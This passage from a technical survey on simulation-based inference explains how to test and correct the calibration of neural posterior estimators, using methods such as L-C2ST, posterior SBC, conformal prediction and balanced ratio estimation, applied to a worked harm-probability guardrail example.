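This identity is exact whenever q is positive everywhere in H that p is. For the narrow network, the average ratio is 3.5 above θ = 2, so a correct method could not certify that the risk is below 5%. To certify a small risk, a user has to bound this average, and a good fit outside H is not enough.

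The error in a harm probability is hardest to control when the reported risk is small, because draws from q then rarely land in H. When Q(H) is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 draws contains one harmful value on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. If q leaves out part of H, no draw from q will land in the missing part, and the true harm probability can be large even if the reported probability is zero.

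## Testing calibration at one observation

A guardrail decides about one reading at a time, whereas simulation-based calibration averages over every reading the model could produce. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, define a property that concerns a single observation. A network is locally consistent at x₀ if its posterior there equals the true one:

q(θ | x₀) = p(θ | x₀) for every θ

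Local tests take this equation as their null hypothesis and look for evidence against it at the x₀ that the user has actually seen.

A test that averages over observations can miss local errors of opposite sign. Suppose a network in the worked example returns the right standard deviation, 0.707, but puts the mean 0.2 too low for positive readings and 0.2 too high for negative ones. At x = 2, its posterior has mean 0.8 and gives a harm probability of 4.5%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would therefore allow an action whose true harm probability is 7.9%.

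In simulated cases with positive readings, the true parameter θ* lies above this network's median 61% of the time. The figure is 39% for negative readings and exactly 50% over all readings. Over all readings, the ranks are also nearly uniform, and their cumulative distribution never differs from a uniform one by more than about one percentage point. With 10,000 simulated cases, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of uniformity rejects at the 5% level only if the observed difference is at least about 1.4 points, so this network would usually pass.

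### Regressing coverage on the data

Zhao and co-authors proposed the local coverage test, which uses the same kind of simulated pairs as an average test but keeps track of the data that each pair contains. For a single parameter it works as follows:

1. Draw pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ) from the prior and the simulator, separate from the training set.
2. For each pair, compute uᵢ, the share of the network's posterior q(θ | xᵢ) that lies below θᵢ. If the network is exact, uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of xᵢ.
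3. For each of several levels α, such as 5%, 10% and so on, train a regression model that predicts from x the probability that u is at most α.
4. Evaluate the regressions at x₀ and average the squared differences between the predictions and α.
5. Replace every uᵢ with a uniform random number, retrain the regressions and recompute the average. Many repetitions show how large it gets by chance when q is exact.

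The simplest regression is an average over nearby readings. Of 10,000 simulated pairs in the worked example, about 208 have a reading between 1.9 and 2.1. For the network that is 0.2 too low, θ would exceed the network's median in about 127 of these, compared with 104 if the network were calibrated. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the local test would probably detect an error that the average test usually misses with the same simulations.

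This works because the data consist of one number. If the data had eight independent coordinates, about one simulated case in thirty trillion would be this close to the observation in all of them. A regression on such data would have to rely on cases that are not close to x₀, so its prediction at x₀ would depend on how well it generalizes, which is what the user doubts about the original network.

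Several parameters have no single ordering from low to high, so testers can instead define uᵢ as the share of q's probability that lies where the density is higher than at θᵢ. This checks the coverage of highest-density regions, but it is much less sensitive to a shifted mean. At x = 2, the 95% region of the network whose mean is 0.2 too low still contains θ 94.1% of the time. The check can also miss an error completely. If the true posterior were the upper half of a Gaussian q with its density doubled, every highest-density region would have exactly the right coverage, but the probability of harm above any limit in that half would be twice the reported one.

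### A classifier trained on simulated pairs

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two sets of draws come from the same distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier can do no better than guessing, the test finds no difference. Applied directly to a posterior, the test needs draws from the true posterior at x₀, which nobody has. L-C2ST, the local version by Linhart and colleagues, needs only simulated pairs:

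1. Draw calibration pairs (θ, x) from the prior and the simulator, and label them 1.
2. For each x in this set, draw a parameter value from q(θ | x), combine it with the same x, and label the new pair 0.
3. Train a classifier on all the pairs. Its output d(θ, x) is the estimated probability that a pair has label 1.
4. At x₀, draw parameter values from q(θ | x₀) and average (d − 1/2)² over them.
5. Shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and recompute the average, many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the original one.

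Both classes have the same distribution of x, so p(x) cancels and the best possible classifier is

d*(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + q(θ | x))

This equals 1/2 for every θ exactly when q is right at that x. Linhart and colleagues prove that, with the best possible classifier and unlimited draws, the average in step 4 is zero if and only if the network is locally consistent at x₀. Once trained, the classifier can test any number of observations.

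In the worked example, the narrow network has standard deviation 0.5 at x = 2, and d* is 0.41 at θ = 1, 0.66 at θ = 2 and 0.97 at θ = 3. The average in step 4 would be about 0.007, out of a possible 0.25. A real classifier, trained on a finite sample, produces a positive average even when the posterior is exact, and step 5 measures how large that average tends to be.

A faster version, L-C2ST-NF, applies to normalizing flows, which are networks that produce posterior draws by applying an invertible transformation to Gaussian noise. It inverts the transformation on the simulated parameters and tests whether the result is standard Gaussian noise. The null distribution does not depend on the network under test, so the user can compute it once and reuse it for other networks trained on the same problem.

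Linhart and colleagues tried both versions on two benchmark problems for which MCMC could supply the true posterior. Two Moons has two parameters and two data values, and SLCP has five parameters and eight data values. They trained networks on different numbers of simulations, used 10,000 further pairs for calibration, and ran each test 50 times at ten observations. The false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%.

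For comparison, Linhart and colleagues ran the direct test with draws from the true posterior. It rejected the networks at least 90% of the time at every training budget, so even the best-trained networks were detectably wrong. The local tests rejected less often as the training budget grew. On Two Moons, this is partly because the networks were getting close to the true posterior. On SLCP, the local statistics fell much faster than the one based on true posterior draws, so the local tests increasingly missed the remaining errors. They suggest this may be because SLCP has more data values.

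Linhart and colleagues also varied the number of calibration pairs for networks trained on only 1,000 simulations. On Two Moons, L-C2ST-NF reached full power with 2,000 pairs, twice the number of simulations used for training, while the highest-density version of the local coverage test needed about 5,000. On SLCP, the local coverage test never reached full power. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to the local coverage test, because they ran it with its default settings.

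Their larger example is a model of brain signals with four parameters and time series of 1,024 values. They trained the network on 50,000 simulations and used 10,000 more for calibration. SBC on the individual parameters detected no fault, although an average test of highest-density regions did. They then applied L-C2ST-NF to nine simulated observations that differed only in the gain parameter, which ranged from −20 to 20. The test statistic was lowest near zero and rose towards both ends. At a gain of 10 the test rejected the network, and the classifier's output suggested that the posterior was too wide for every pair of parameters. These local results are more useful than a single result for the whole network because they show where it needs more training. However, they had no true posterior against which to confirm the pattern.

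A harm probability can be badly wrong without affecting the statistic much. Each draw from q contributes at most 0.25 to the average, so the harmful region H contributes at most a quarter of Q(H), the reported harm probability. If harm begins at θ = 3, the narrow network reports 0.003%, and H contributes less than 0.00001 even though the true probability is 74 times as high. The test also evaluates d only at draws from q. Suppose q is correct except that it leaves out a separate peak holding 5% of the true posterior. If that peak is the harmful region, the reported harm probability is zero instead of 5%. But d* is 0.487 wherever q has any mass, so the average is 0.00016, about a fortieth of its value for the narrow network.

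### Simulating from the posterior under test

Draws from the prior rarely produce data close to the observation, which is why the local coverage test and L-C2ST have to generalize from other data. *Posterior SBC* avoids this by drawing parameters from the network's own posterior at x₀:

1. Draw θ′ from q(θ | x₀).
2. Run the simulator at θ′ to produce new data y.
3. Give the network x₀ and y together, and draw from the posterior q(θ | x₀, y) that it returns.
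4. Rank θ′ among these draws.
5. Repeat, and test whether the ranks are uniform.

The method works because a posterior can serve as the prior for the next data set. If inference is exact, θ′ and the draws in step 3 have the same distribution given x₀ and y. The network has to accept about twice as much data as the user observed, so its training must cover data sets of different sizes.

Two of the paper's three case studies use MCMC. One fits a model with 50 groups of five observations each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways that pose different difficulties for the sampler. Ordinary SBC with 500 rounds found no noticeable problem with either version. Posterior SBC, also with 500 rounds, found that one version failed on data with large differences between groups and little noise, while the other failed on data with small differences and a lot of noise. The second case study models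 hare and lynx populations. Ordinary SBC suggested a problem after 250 rounds, which took 6.5 hours, but posterior SBC ran 500 rounds in 2.5 hours and found no problem for the historical data. The parameter combinations that caused trouble under the prior were implausible given those data.

The third case study applies amortized inference to two models of human decision-making, using two real data sets that combine behaviour and brain recordings. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both networks. Posterior SBC found a minor problem with the first network on one data set, and a severe problem with the second network on both, in the parameter for average visual encoding time. The check took very little extra computation. However, a failure can come from the approximate posterior for the enlarged data set as well as from the original one, so the result does not establish how wrong the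 original posteriors were.

The parameters come from the posterior being tested, so its errors also affect the test. Suppose the narrow network's standard deviation is 0.707 times the correct one after two readings, as it is after one. Under posterior SBC at x = 2, only 15% of its ranks fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the range, compared with 24% under ordinary SBC, because the θ′ values are too close together. A run of 1,000 rounds would still detect this error but could miss a smaller error.

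*Posterior SBC* describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, and calls it "very unlikely" that biased inference would stay consistent when it receives more data. The network whose posterior mean is 0.2 too low at x = 2 is a possible counterexample. Its posterior is exactly what Bayes' rule would give with a prior centred on −0.4 instead of 0. Suppose that after any second reading its mean is too low by 0.133, the error this wrong prior would then cause. The second posterior is then an exact update of the first, so the ranks are uniform however many rounds the user runs. The network passes the test even though it reports a harm probability of 4.5% instead of 7.9%.

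Such errors may well be rare for MCMC, because there is no reason a stuck sampler's output would match the posterior for a different prior. They seem more plausible for a trained network. If its developers discarded failed simulations before training, and failures were more common for some parameter values, the network would learn the posterior for a slightly different prior. Adding ordinary SBC does not necessarily help, since the errors can cancel across readings, as they did above. A test that starts from prior draws and examines readings near 2 could find the error.

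A network that returns the prior for any data passes posterior SBC too, unless the user also ranks the likelihood of the data, as in the paper's MCMC studies.

### Widening the starting region

Picchini (September 2026), in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, tries to reduce the dependence on the starting posterior. The method draws parameters from g_λ, a version of the fitted posterior with its standard deviations multiplied by λ (for a Gaussian mixture, λ widens each component). It simulates new data y* for each draw, infers the parameter from y* alone with g_λ as the prior, and checks the ranks. When λ is 1 and g is the posterior itself, this is posterior SBC. With a larger λ, the draws reach parameter values that an overconfident posterior underweights.

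Picchini fits a local approximation once for each λ, with 2,000 simulations, and tests it on another 2,000, because repeating the full inference for every simulated data set would be slow.

A failure at λ = 1 still matters if the test passes at a larger λ. If inference is wrong in a small central region but correct around it, a wider design dilutes the error by including more of the surrounding region. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, as in an average test. Picchini therefore still treats a failure at λ = 1 as evidence of a problem near the reported posterior. The test does not identify the cause, which could be the local approximation itself.

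The method was tested on ten simulated epidemics with known reference posteriors, at six values of λ from 1 to 2. Each posterior was fitted with 50,000 simulations. The main text reports that eight of the ten epidemics passed at λ = 1, but the supplement lists nine. None passed at λ = 2. According to the supplement, the only epidemic that failed at every λ was also the only one whose fitted posterior looked unsatisfactory beside the reference, which is encouraging but is only one case. Another epidemic passed at 1 and 1.25 but failed at 1.05 and 1.1, so results did not change steadily with λ. Some of the failures could be due to chance. Two parameters and six values of λ give twelve checks per epidemic. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an exact method would fail at least one 46% of the time.

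In a predator-prey model, one of three parameters already failed at λ = 1. With real data on *E. coli* infections, all parameters passed at every λ below 2.

Passing the test at every λ would not show that the reported posterior is right. In the worked example, the narrow posterior gives g₁ a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the local inference is exact with g₁ as its prior, the ranks are uniform. The same is true for any wider g_λ, because the test takes g_λ as given and checks only how well the local method updates from it. The 2.3% harm probability comes from g₁ itself, so the test does not check it. Picchini likewise warns against reading results for λ above 1 as direct statements about the calibration of the reported posterior.

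### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects a posterior with a given error. Suppose a user thinks q is equally likely to be exact or to have a particular error. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects that error 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that q is exact from 50% to only 58%. With 90% power, a pass would raise that probability to 90%.

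Deistler and colleagues used L-C2ST on a model of a crab neural circuit with 31 parameters and 18 summary statistics. They trained five networks on three million simulations and averaged their posteriors. With 20,000 further simulations, the test detected no error at the experimental recording they wanted to analyse. The classifier had to learn a function of 49 variables from those 20,000 simulations, so it may have had little power against subtle errors. Deistler and colleagues also warn that a local check that trains another network can mislead if that network has not converged properly.

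The user can estimate the test's power by deliberately introducing an error. They treat q as the true posterior, make a distorted copy (for example, with all standard deviations reduced by 30%), and run L-C2ST on the copy with the usual number of calibration pairs. The share of repeated runs that reject at x₀ estimates the power against that distortion. If the test rarely detects a 30% reduction, a pass for the original network is poor evidence that its spread is right. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error the user tried.

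A more useful null hypothesis for a guardrail would be that the action is too dangerous. The guardrail would then allow the action only if the evidence rejects that hypothesis. In the worked example, a user could run this test without the network by counting how many of the 208 simulated cases with readings between 1.9 and 2.1 have θ above 2. A count of five or fewer would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the average harm probability over that range is below 5%. The expected count is about 16, so the guardrail would almost certainly block the action. But the test needs enough simulated cases close to the observation, and these are rarely available when the data have many dimensions.

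## Conformal correction of credible regions

Calibration tests can reveal that a posterior is too narrow, but they don't correct it. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of simulated pairs to resize one part of the output, the credible region. This is a set of parameter values that should contain θ with a stated probability. In the worked example, the network's 90% interval at x = 2 is 1 ± 0.82, which is too short because the true posterior puts only 75.5% of its mass there.

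### Setting the size of the region with simulated pairs

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe for any model that can score possible answers. For a posterior network, it works as follows:

1. Draw n new pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ) from the prior and the simulator, separate from the training set.
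2. Give each pair the score 1/q(θᵢ | xᵢ), which is high when the network gave the true parameter a low density.
3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold τ, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the desired coverage.
4. For a new query x, return all values of θ with 1/q(θ | x) ≤ τ.

With 999 calibration pairs and a desired coverage of 95%, k is 950. If the new query also comes from the prior and the simulator, its score and the 999 calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The region contains θ exactly when the new score is no higher than the 950th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 950 or lower. The probability of this is 950/1,000, or 95%, and ties can only raise it.

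The proof does not depend on the quality of q. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise scores give valid regions, though useless ones. The correction also does not improve the network that returns the prior for every x, because its average coverage is already right.

The 95% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and queries. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) uses the binomial distribution to derive a second guarantee, which applies to the calibration set a user has already drawn. With 999 calibration pairs, the user can be 95% confident that the regions' coverage, averaged over queries, is at least 93.8%. With 99,999 pairs, which a simulator can often supply, this lower bound rises to 94.9%.

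In the worked example, suppose the network makes the same error at every reading. The score then depends only on the distance between θ and the posterior mean, x/2, so the threshold gives every interval the same half-width. With many calibration pairs, the 95% half-width approaches 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.39, compared with the network's 0.98, and the 90% half-width approaches 1.16, compared with 0.82. Both intervals widen by a factor of √2, the ratio of the true standard deviation to the network's, and both match the exact posterior intervals at x = 2. With 999 pairs, the 95% half-width typically differs from 1.39 by about 0.04.

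### CANVI and the cost of a poor posterior

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure under the name CANVI. It adds a step that selects, from several trained networks, the one whose corrected regions have the smallest average volume. This selection breaks exchangeability, because the selected network's regions may be small only by chance on that calibration set. CANVI therefore draws a second calibration set of the same size and recomputes the threshold for the selected network.

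Patel and colleagues tested three training objectives on two models. One is a two-parameter time series in which the size of each shock depends on the previous one. The other simulates the light spectra of galaxies and has eleven parameters. The table shows the coverage of 95% regions before and after correction. Region volumes are comparable only within a model, and those for the galaxy model are rough estimates.

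| Model | Training objective | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average volume after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | ELBO | 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.32 |
| Time series | Importance-weighted ELBO | 40.7% | 95.5% | 1.42 |
| Time series | Simulated pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 0.75 |
| Galaxy spectra | ELBO | 68.2% | 95.0% | Infinite |
| Galaxy spectra | Importance-weighted ELBO | 92.5% | 95.1% | 1.4 billion |
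| Galaxy spectra | Simulated pairs | 95.3% | 94.6% | 5.4 million |

The correction fixed the average coverage in every case, even when coverage started at 4%. But the corrected regions are still less informative when the posterior is poor. For the time series, the corrected regions of the ELBO network were about 77% larger than those of the network trained on simulated pairs. For the galaxies, the ELBO network gave some true parameters a density so low that the computer rounded the threshold to zero, so the region became the whole parameter space. Patel and colleagues describe the corrected regions of both ELBO-based networks for galaxies as too large to be informative.

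They consider average coverage enough for some scientific uses, such as testing a cosmological model with posteriors from 10,000 observations. It is not enough for a guardrail, because excess coverage on other queries does not make up for under-coverage on the current one.

### Correct on average, wrong for a particular query

Marginal coverage is the probability that a region contains the true parameter, averaged over all queries, and conditional coverage is that probability for one fixed query. A method that always covers the parameter on 95% of queries and never covers it on the other 5% has 95% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under the age of 25.

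In the worked example, the 5% of queries without coverage could be those with readings more than 2.77 from zero. For readings above 2.77, the true harm probability is at least 19%, so the regions would fail on some of the most dangerous queries.

Such a complete failure is unlikely, but smaller differences arise easily. Suppose the network's posterior is exact for negative readings but too narrow for positive ones. A single threshold at the 95% level then gives 98% coverage for negative readings and 92% for positive ones. The interval at x = 2 would be 1 ± 1.24 instead of 1 ± 1.39.

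The correction can distort coverage even when the network is exact. Suppose half the queries come from the usual instrument and half from a much more precise one that leaves a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, and the network returns the exact posterior for both. A narrower posterior has a higher density near its centre, so a shared density threshold cuts off less of it. Coverage is therefore 99.1% for the precise instrument and 90.9% for the usual one. Patel and colleagues state that an exact q gives conditional coverage with their score, but this holds only if the right density threshold is the same for every query, as it is when all posteriors have the same shape.

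### CP4SBI

*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods, LoCart and CDF, meant to bring coverage closer to the stated level at each query.

LoCart fits a regression tree that predicts the score from x. The tree divides the possible data into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own threshold. If the tree split the readings at zero in the example above, the regions would have 95% coverage on both sides. The earlier proof applies within each group, provided the calibration pairs used to grow the tree are not also used to set the thresholds. In their experiments, Cabezas and colleagues use all the pairs for both. This gives up the strict guarantee, but they report that it hardly affects marginal coverage.

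The CDF method keeps a single threshold but changes the score. For each pair, it computes the fraction of the network's posterior that has a lower score than the true parameter θ. A value of 0.9 means θ lies on the edge of the network's 90% region. This puts narrow and wide posteriors on the same scale, so an exact network would have 95% coverage with both instruments. The method does not correct errors that vary between queries. For the network that is too narrow only at positive readings, it would use the network's 98.5% region everywhere, giving 91.5% coverage at positive readings, slightly worse than with the original score.

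Cabezas and colleagues also bound the conditional coverage of the CDF method. With unlimited calibration pairs and posterior draws, Pinsker's inequality again implies that the true posterior probability of the network's region at level t differs from t by at most √(KL(q || p)/2). In the worked example, where the gap KL(q || p) is 0.097 nats, the bound guarantees only that the network's 95% region holds at least 73% of the true posterior. The region actually holds 83%. Using the bound requires knowing the gap for the query, which the method does not estimate.

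The comparison covered ten benchmark problems for which draws from the true posterior are available. Each run used 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration, with a target of 90% coverage. The error measure was the absolute difference between 90% and the coverage at each observation, averaged over observations. With normalizing flows, both methods did better than the alternatives on eight of the ten problems. A single global threshold did better on a predator-prey model. With a diffusion model, LoCart was among the best on seven problems.

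The amount of calibration data affected which method did best. With 2,000 simulations in total, the CDF method was among the best on nine problems, while LoCart did about as well as the global threshold. With 20,000, the CDF method and LoCart were each among the best on seven problems, and the global threshold was among the best on five.

These results are good evidence that local correction usually helps, but not that it makes every query safe. The measure averages over observations, and most of the problems had only ten. LoCart's groups were also broad, because each needed at least 300 calibration pairs. With 2,000 pairs, that allows at most six groups, each containing at least 15% of the pairs. A guarantee for such a group gives little assurance about a small cluster of unusual queries within it.

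### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every query

Finer groups would not remove this problem entirely. Vovk proves a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman about regions with guaranteed conditional coverage. The result has three premises:

- The method learns about the relationship between x and θ only from a finite number of independent pairs.
- The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the joint distribution of x and θ.
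- No single value of x has a positive probability, as is usual for continuous data.

For a real-valued θ, the conclusion is that the regions have infinite expected length at almost every x.

The proof compares two worlds that almost always produce the same calibration data. They differ only in a range of readings around x = 2 so narrow that a reading falls in it once in a million queries. In the second world, θ is always close to 1,000 inside this range. With 999 calibration pairs, there is a 99.9% chance that none falls in the range, in which case the data are the same in both worlds and the method returns the same region at x = 2. Since its guarantee must hold in the second world too, that region must include values near 1,000 with a probability of at least 94.9% even in the first world.

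Narrowing the range brings this probability as close to 95% as we like, and the same argument works for any number in place of 1,000. The region must therefore include each possible value with a probability of at least 95%, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. Barber and colleagues describe a method that meets this requirement by returning the whole real line 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Its regions have conditional coverage at every query but provide no information about θ.

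More calibration pairs do not help, because the argument holds for any finite number. However, the result doesn't rule out coverage at every query for a user who knows more. In the worked example, the exact posterior interval has 95% conditional coverage at every reading, because the Gaussian prior and likelihood exclude a sudden jump to 1,000. If the relationship between x and θ is smooth, coverage at each x can also approach the desired level as the number of pairs grows. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that this is possible "in a very strong sense", but the user doesn't know how close a given finite sample has come. In amortized inference, someone who can evaluate the joint density has information about the query itself, which the first premise excludes and conformal correction does not use.

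Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker requirement would avoid the problem, namely coverage of at least 1 − α on every set of queries with probability at least δ. Raising the marginal coverage to 1 − αδ achieves this. The regions then miss θ on at most a share αδ of all queries, so even if every miss falls in one set of probability δ, the regions miss on at most a share α of that set. For 95% coverage on every set that makes up at least 10% of queries, the marginal coverage must be 99.5%, which would increase the half-width in the worked example from 1.39 to 1.98. Protecting every set that makes up at least 1% of queries would require a half-width of 2.46, and the user would need at least 1,999 calibration pairs to get a finite threshold.

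Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this simple approach in average interval length. The difficulty comes from requiring coverage on every possible set, including sets of unrelated queries.

Vovk shows that if the user names a few groups in advance, setting a separate threshold for each gives valid coverage within each group. In the worked example, the 208 or so simulated pairs with readings between 1.9 and 2.1 would be enough to set a 95% threshold for that range. Barber and colleagues extend the idea to overlapping sets, such as all balls of similar queries with probability at least δ. Whether the resulting intervals are useful depends on the complexity of the collection of sets. Barber and colleagues measure this complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the sets can separate in every possible way. The VC dimension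 of balls in d dimensions is d + 1.

With n calibration pairs, their intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), which is about 12 for δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but it suggests that local guarantees are realistic for a few summary statistics and not for raw data with hundreds of values. If d is at least 2n + 1, a guarantee for all such balls is no easier to achieve than one for all sets of probability δ.

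### What a valid region gives a guardrail

The correction changes the credible region but not q, so in the worked example the reported harm probability stays at 2.3% and the guardrail still allows the action.

A user could try to recover the harm probability from the corrected regions. The 84.3% region at x = 2 runs from 0 to 2, the harm limit. If its coverage is right at this reading, θ lies outside it with probability 15.7%, so the harm probability is at most 15.7%. If the posterior is also symmetric, half of that probability lies above 2, which gives the correct harm probability of 7.9%. But this reasoning requires conditional coverage, which the correction provides here only because the network's error is the same at every reading.

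The impossibility argument also applies to the harm probability itself. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on this probability that is valid at every query with 95% confidence, whatever the joint distribution. If harm is certain inside the narrow range of readings in the second world, the limit there must be 100% with a probability of at least 95%. Because the calibration data look the same in both worlds, the limit in that range must be nearly as likely to be 100% in the first world. The harm probability at a query is a conditional average of a variable that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several similar impossibility results for conditional averages.

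Marginal coverage does support a weaker claim. If the guardrail allows an action only when the corrected 95% region lies entirely below the harm limit, a harmful action can get through only when the region misses θ, which happens on at most 5% of all queries. In the worked example, this bound is uninformative because θ exceeds 2 on only 2.3% of queries, so even a guardrail that allowed every action would satisfy it.

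The region needs much higher coverage to be useful. With 99.9% regions, harmful actions that the guardrail allows make up at most 0.1% of all queries. The half-width is then 2.33, so the guardrail allows an action only when the reading is below −0.65, which is 32% of the time. Harmful actions are therefore at most about 0.3% of those allowed, but again only on average. A guardrail that used the exact posterior and a 5% threshold would allow 88% of actions. To limit harmful approvals to one in a million queries, the user would need at least 999,999 calibration pairs.

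The impossibility result does not arise if the calibration draws all come from the true posterior for the same data. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) applies conformal prediction to such draws to summarize posteriors over complicated objects, such as ways of dividing patients into groups. Its coverage guarantee is about posterior probability for the data set at hand. However, a guardrail that had such draws wouldn't need a region, since it could count how many of them are harmful.

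All guarantees based on simulated pairs depend on the simulator being accurate. If the instrument in the worked example reads one unit too low, the corrected 95% intervals contain the real θ only 89% of the time. Patel and colleagues leave wrong simulators to future work. Calibrating on real cases with known outcomes would correct the average coverage if later queries resemble those cases.

That condition can fail even when the simulator describes the instrument correctly. If the parameters behind the real queries were centred on 2 instead of 0, the corrected 95% intervals would contain them only 71% of the time. The condition can also fail because the mix of readings changes, even if the posterior for each reading stays the same. For the network whose intervals are too narrow only at positive readings, coverage would fall from 95% to 92% if only positive readings arrived. An agent that chooses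 its own queries could cause such a shift.

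## Conservative estimators, and what they are conservative about

Conformal correction resizes credible regions after training. Other methods change the training so that a wrong posterior is more likely to be too wide than too narrow. They aim for a conservative posterior, whose credible regions at every level have expected coverage of at least that level. If the direction of the error were known in advance, a guardrail could rely on a network without knowing the size of the error, but the direction would have to be known for the harm probability as well as for the credible regions.

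### Balancing a classifier

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, start from a method that obtains the posterior from a classifier. The classifier receives equal numbers of matched pairs, in which the simulator produced x from θ, and mismatched pairs, in which θ is an unrelated draw from the prior. Its output d̂(θ, x) is the estimated probability that a pair is matched. The best possible classifier is

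d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + p(θ))

The ratio d/(1 − d) is therefore the posterior density divided by the prior density, so multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior. A classifier that outputs 1/2 for every pair gives a ratio of 1, so the estimated posterior equals the prior.

A classifier is balanced if

E_matched[d̂] + E_mismatched[d̂] = 1

A balanced classifier's average output over all pairs is 1/2. Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared difference between the two sides of the balance condition, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The best possible classifier is balanced, so the penalty does not change the result that training would reach with unlimited simulations.

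A short calculation shows why the condition discourages narrow posteriors. Let q = p(θ) × d̂/(1 − d̂) be the network's posterior, and suppose that it integrates to one. Then p(θ) × d̂ = q × (1 − d̂), so the average of d̂ over mismatched pairs is 1 − E_q[d̂], where E_q averages over simulated data and over draws from q. The balancing condition becomes

E_matched[d̂] = E_q[d̂]

The output d̂ is high where q exceeds the prior. If q is too narrow, the true parameters fall in those regions less often than draws from q do, so the left side is too small. For the narrow network in the worked example, the sum in the original condition is about 0.93 instead of 1.

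Delaunoy and colleagues prove that every balanced classifier satisfies two inequalities:

E_matched[d/d̂] ≥ 1

E_mismatched[(1 − d)/(1 − d̂)] ≥ 1

To prove the first result, they note that (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)) × d̂ integrates to one when d̂ is balanced, so it is a probability density. The KL divergence from p(θ, x) to this density equals E_matched[log(d/d̂)], which therefore cannot be negative, and the result follows by Jensen's inequality. They conclude that a balanced classifier tends to be less certain than the best possible one, which puts its posterior between the prior and the true posterior.

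The inequalities are weaker than this suggests, because an average ratio can be large merely because d̂ is far too small in the tails. The narrow network has an infinite average for this reason, so it satisfies the first inequality even though it violates the second. Delaunoy's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, acknowledges that these properties only provide an intuition and that nobody has established a direct link to coverage.

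### What balancing achieves and what it costs

The experimental evidence is stronger. The thesis reports results on six problems, including epidemics, queues and gravitational waves. It uses the same range of simulation budgets as Hermans and colleagues and measures coverage on 10,000 new cases. Ordinary ratio estimation was again often overconfident. With λ = 100, the balanced version was conservative on average over five trained networks, for every problem and budget.

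Balancing makes the posterior less sharp. The balanced networks gave the true parameters a lower average log density than unbalanced ones did, although the difference shrank as the number of simulations grew. On a particle physics problem with 1,024 simulations, Delaunoy and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ from 1 to about 33,000. Small values left the posterior overconfident, coverage became sufficient at about 25, and from about 1,000 the posterior began to collapse to the prior. They recommend raising λ until a coverage test passes. The assurance therefore comes from the test, and the penalty only makes the test easier to pass.

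*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extends the penalty to any network that outputs a posterior density, by setting d̂ = q/(q + p(θ)). The balanced networks were conservative on most of five problems. The exception was Two Moons, where every method was overconfident, with or without balancing. It was also difficult to train normalizing flows to meet the condition on two problems when simulations were few, perhaps because a flow has to learn the prior as well as the effect of the data. Starting the training close to the prior reduced the difficulty. Methods that supply only draws from q cannot use the penalty, because it requires the density.

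The thesis also describes a more direct method by Falkiewicz and co-authors, which penalizes poor coverage itself during training but takes more computation. The thesis found that most applied papers reporting overconfidence did nothing to correct it.

### Bayesian neural networks when simulations are few

With only a few dozen simulations, many networks fit the training data equally well but give different posteriors for new data. Ordinary training selects one of these networks, and its posterior does not reflect the differences. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which training updates by Bayes' rule. To answer a query, the user draws many sets of weights and averages the posteriors they produce, so the average is wide where those posteriors differ.

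The result depends on the distribution over network weights before training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* reports that the usual choice, independent Gaussians, gives poor coverage before the network has seen any data. The thesis instead chooses the distribution so that the average output of the untrained networks approximates the prior over θ, which has exact average coverage.

On four benchmark problems, these networks were conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. They sometimes needed several orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to assign the same density to the true parameters. Reducing the weight of the initial distribution to 1% of its normal value made them sharper but more prone to overconfidence. Each answer required 100 network evaluations.

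The thesis also tests the method on simulations of how matter is spread through the universe. Producing 44,100 of them took more than 35 million hours of processor time. The experiment used 2,000, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations, while a Bayesian one with the 1% weight was conservative. With 200 test cases, a measured coverage of 95% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The thesis states that the method has no theoretical guarantee of being conservative.

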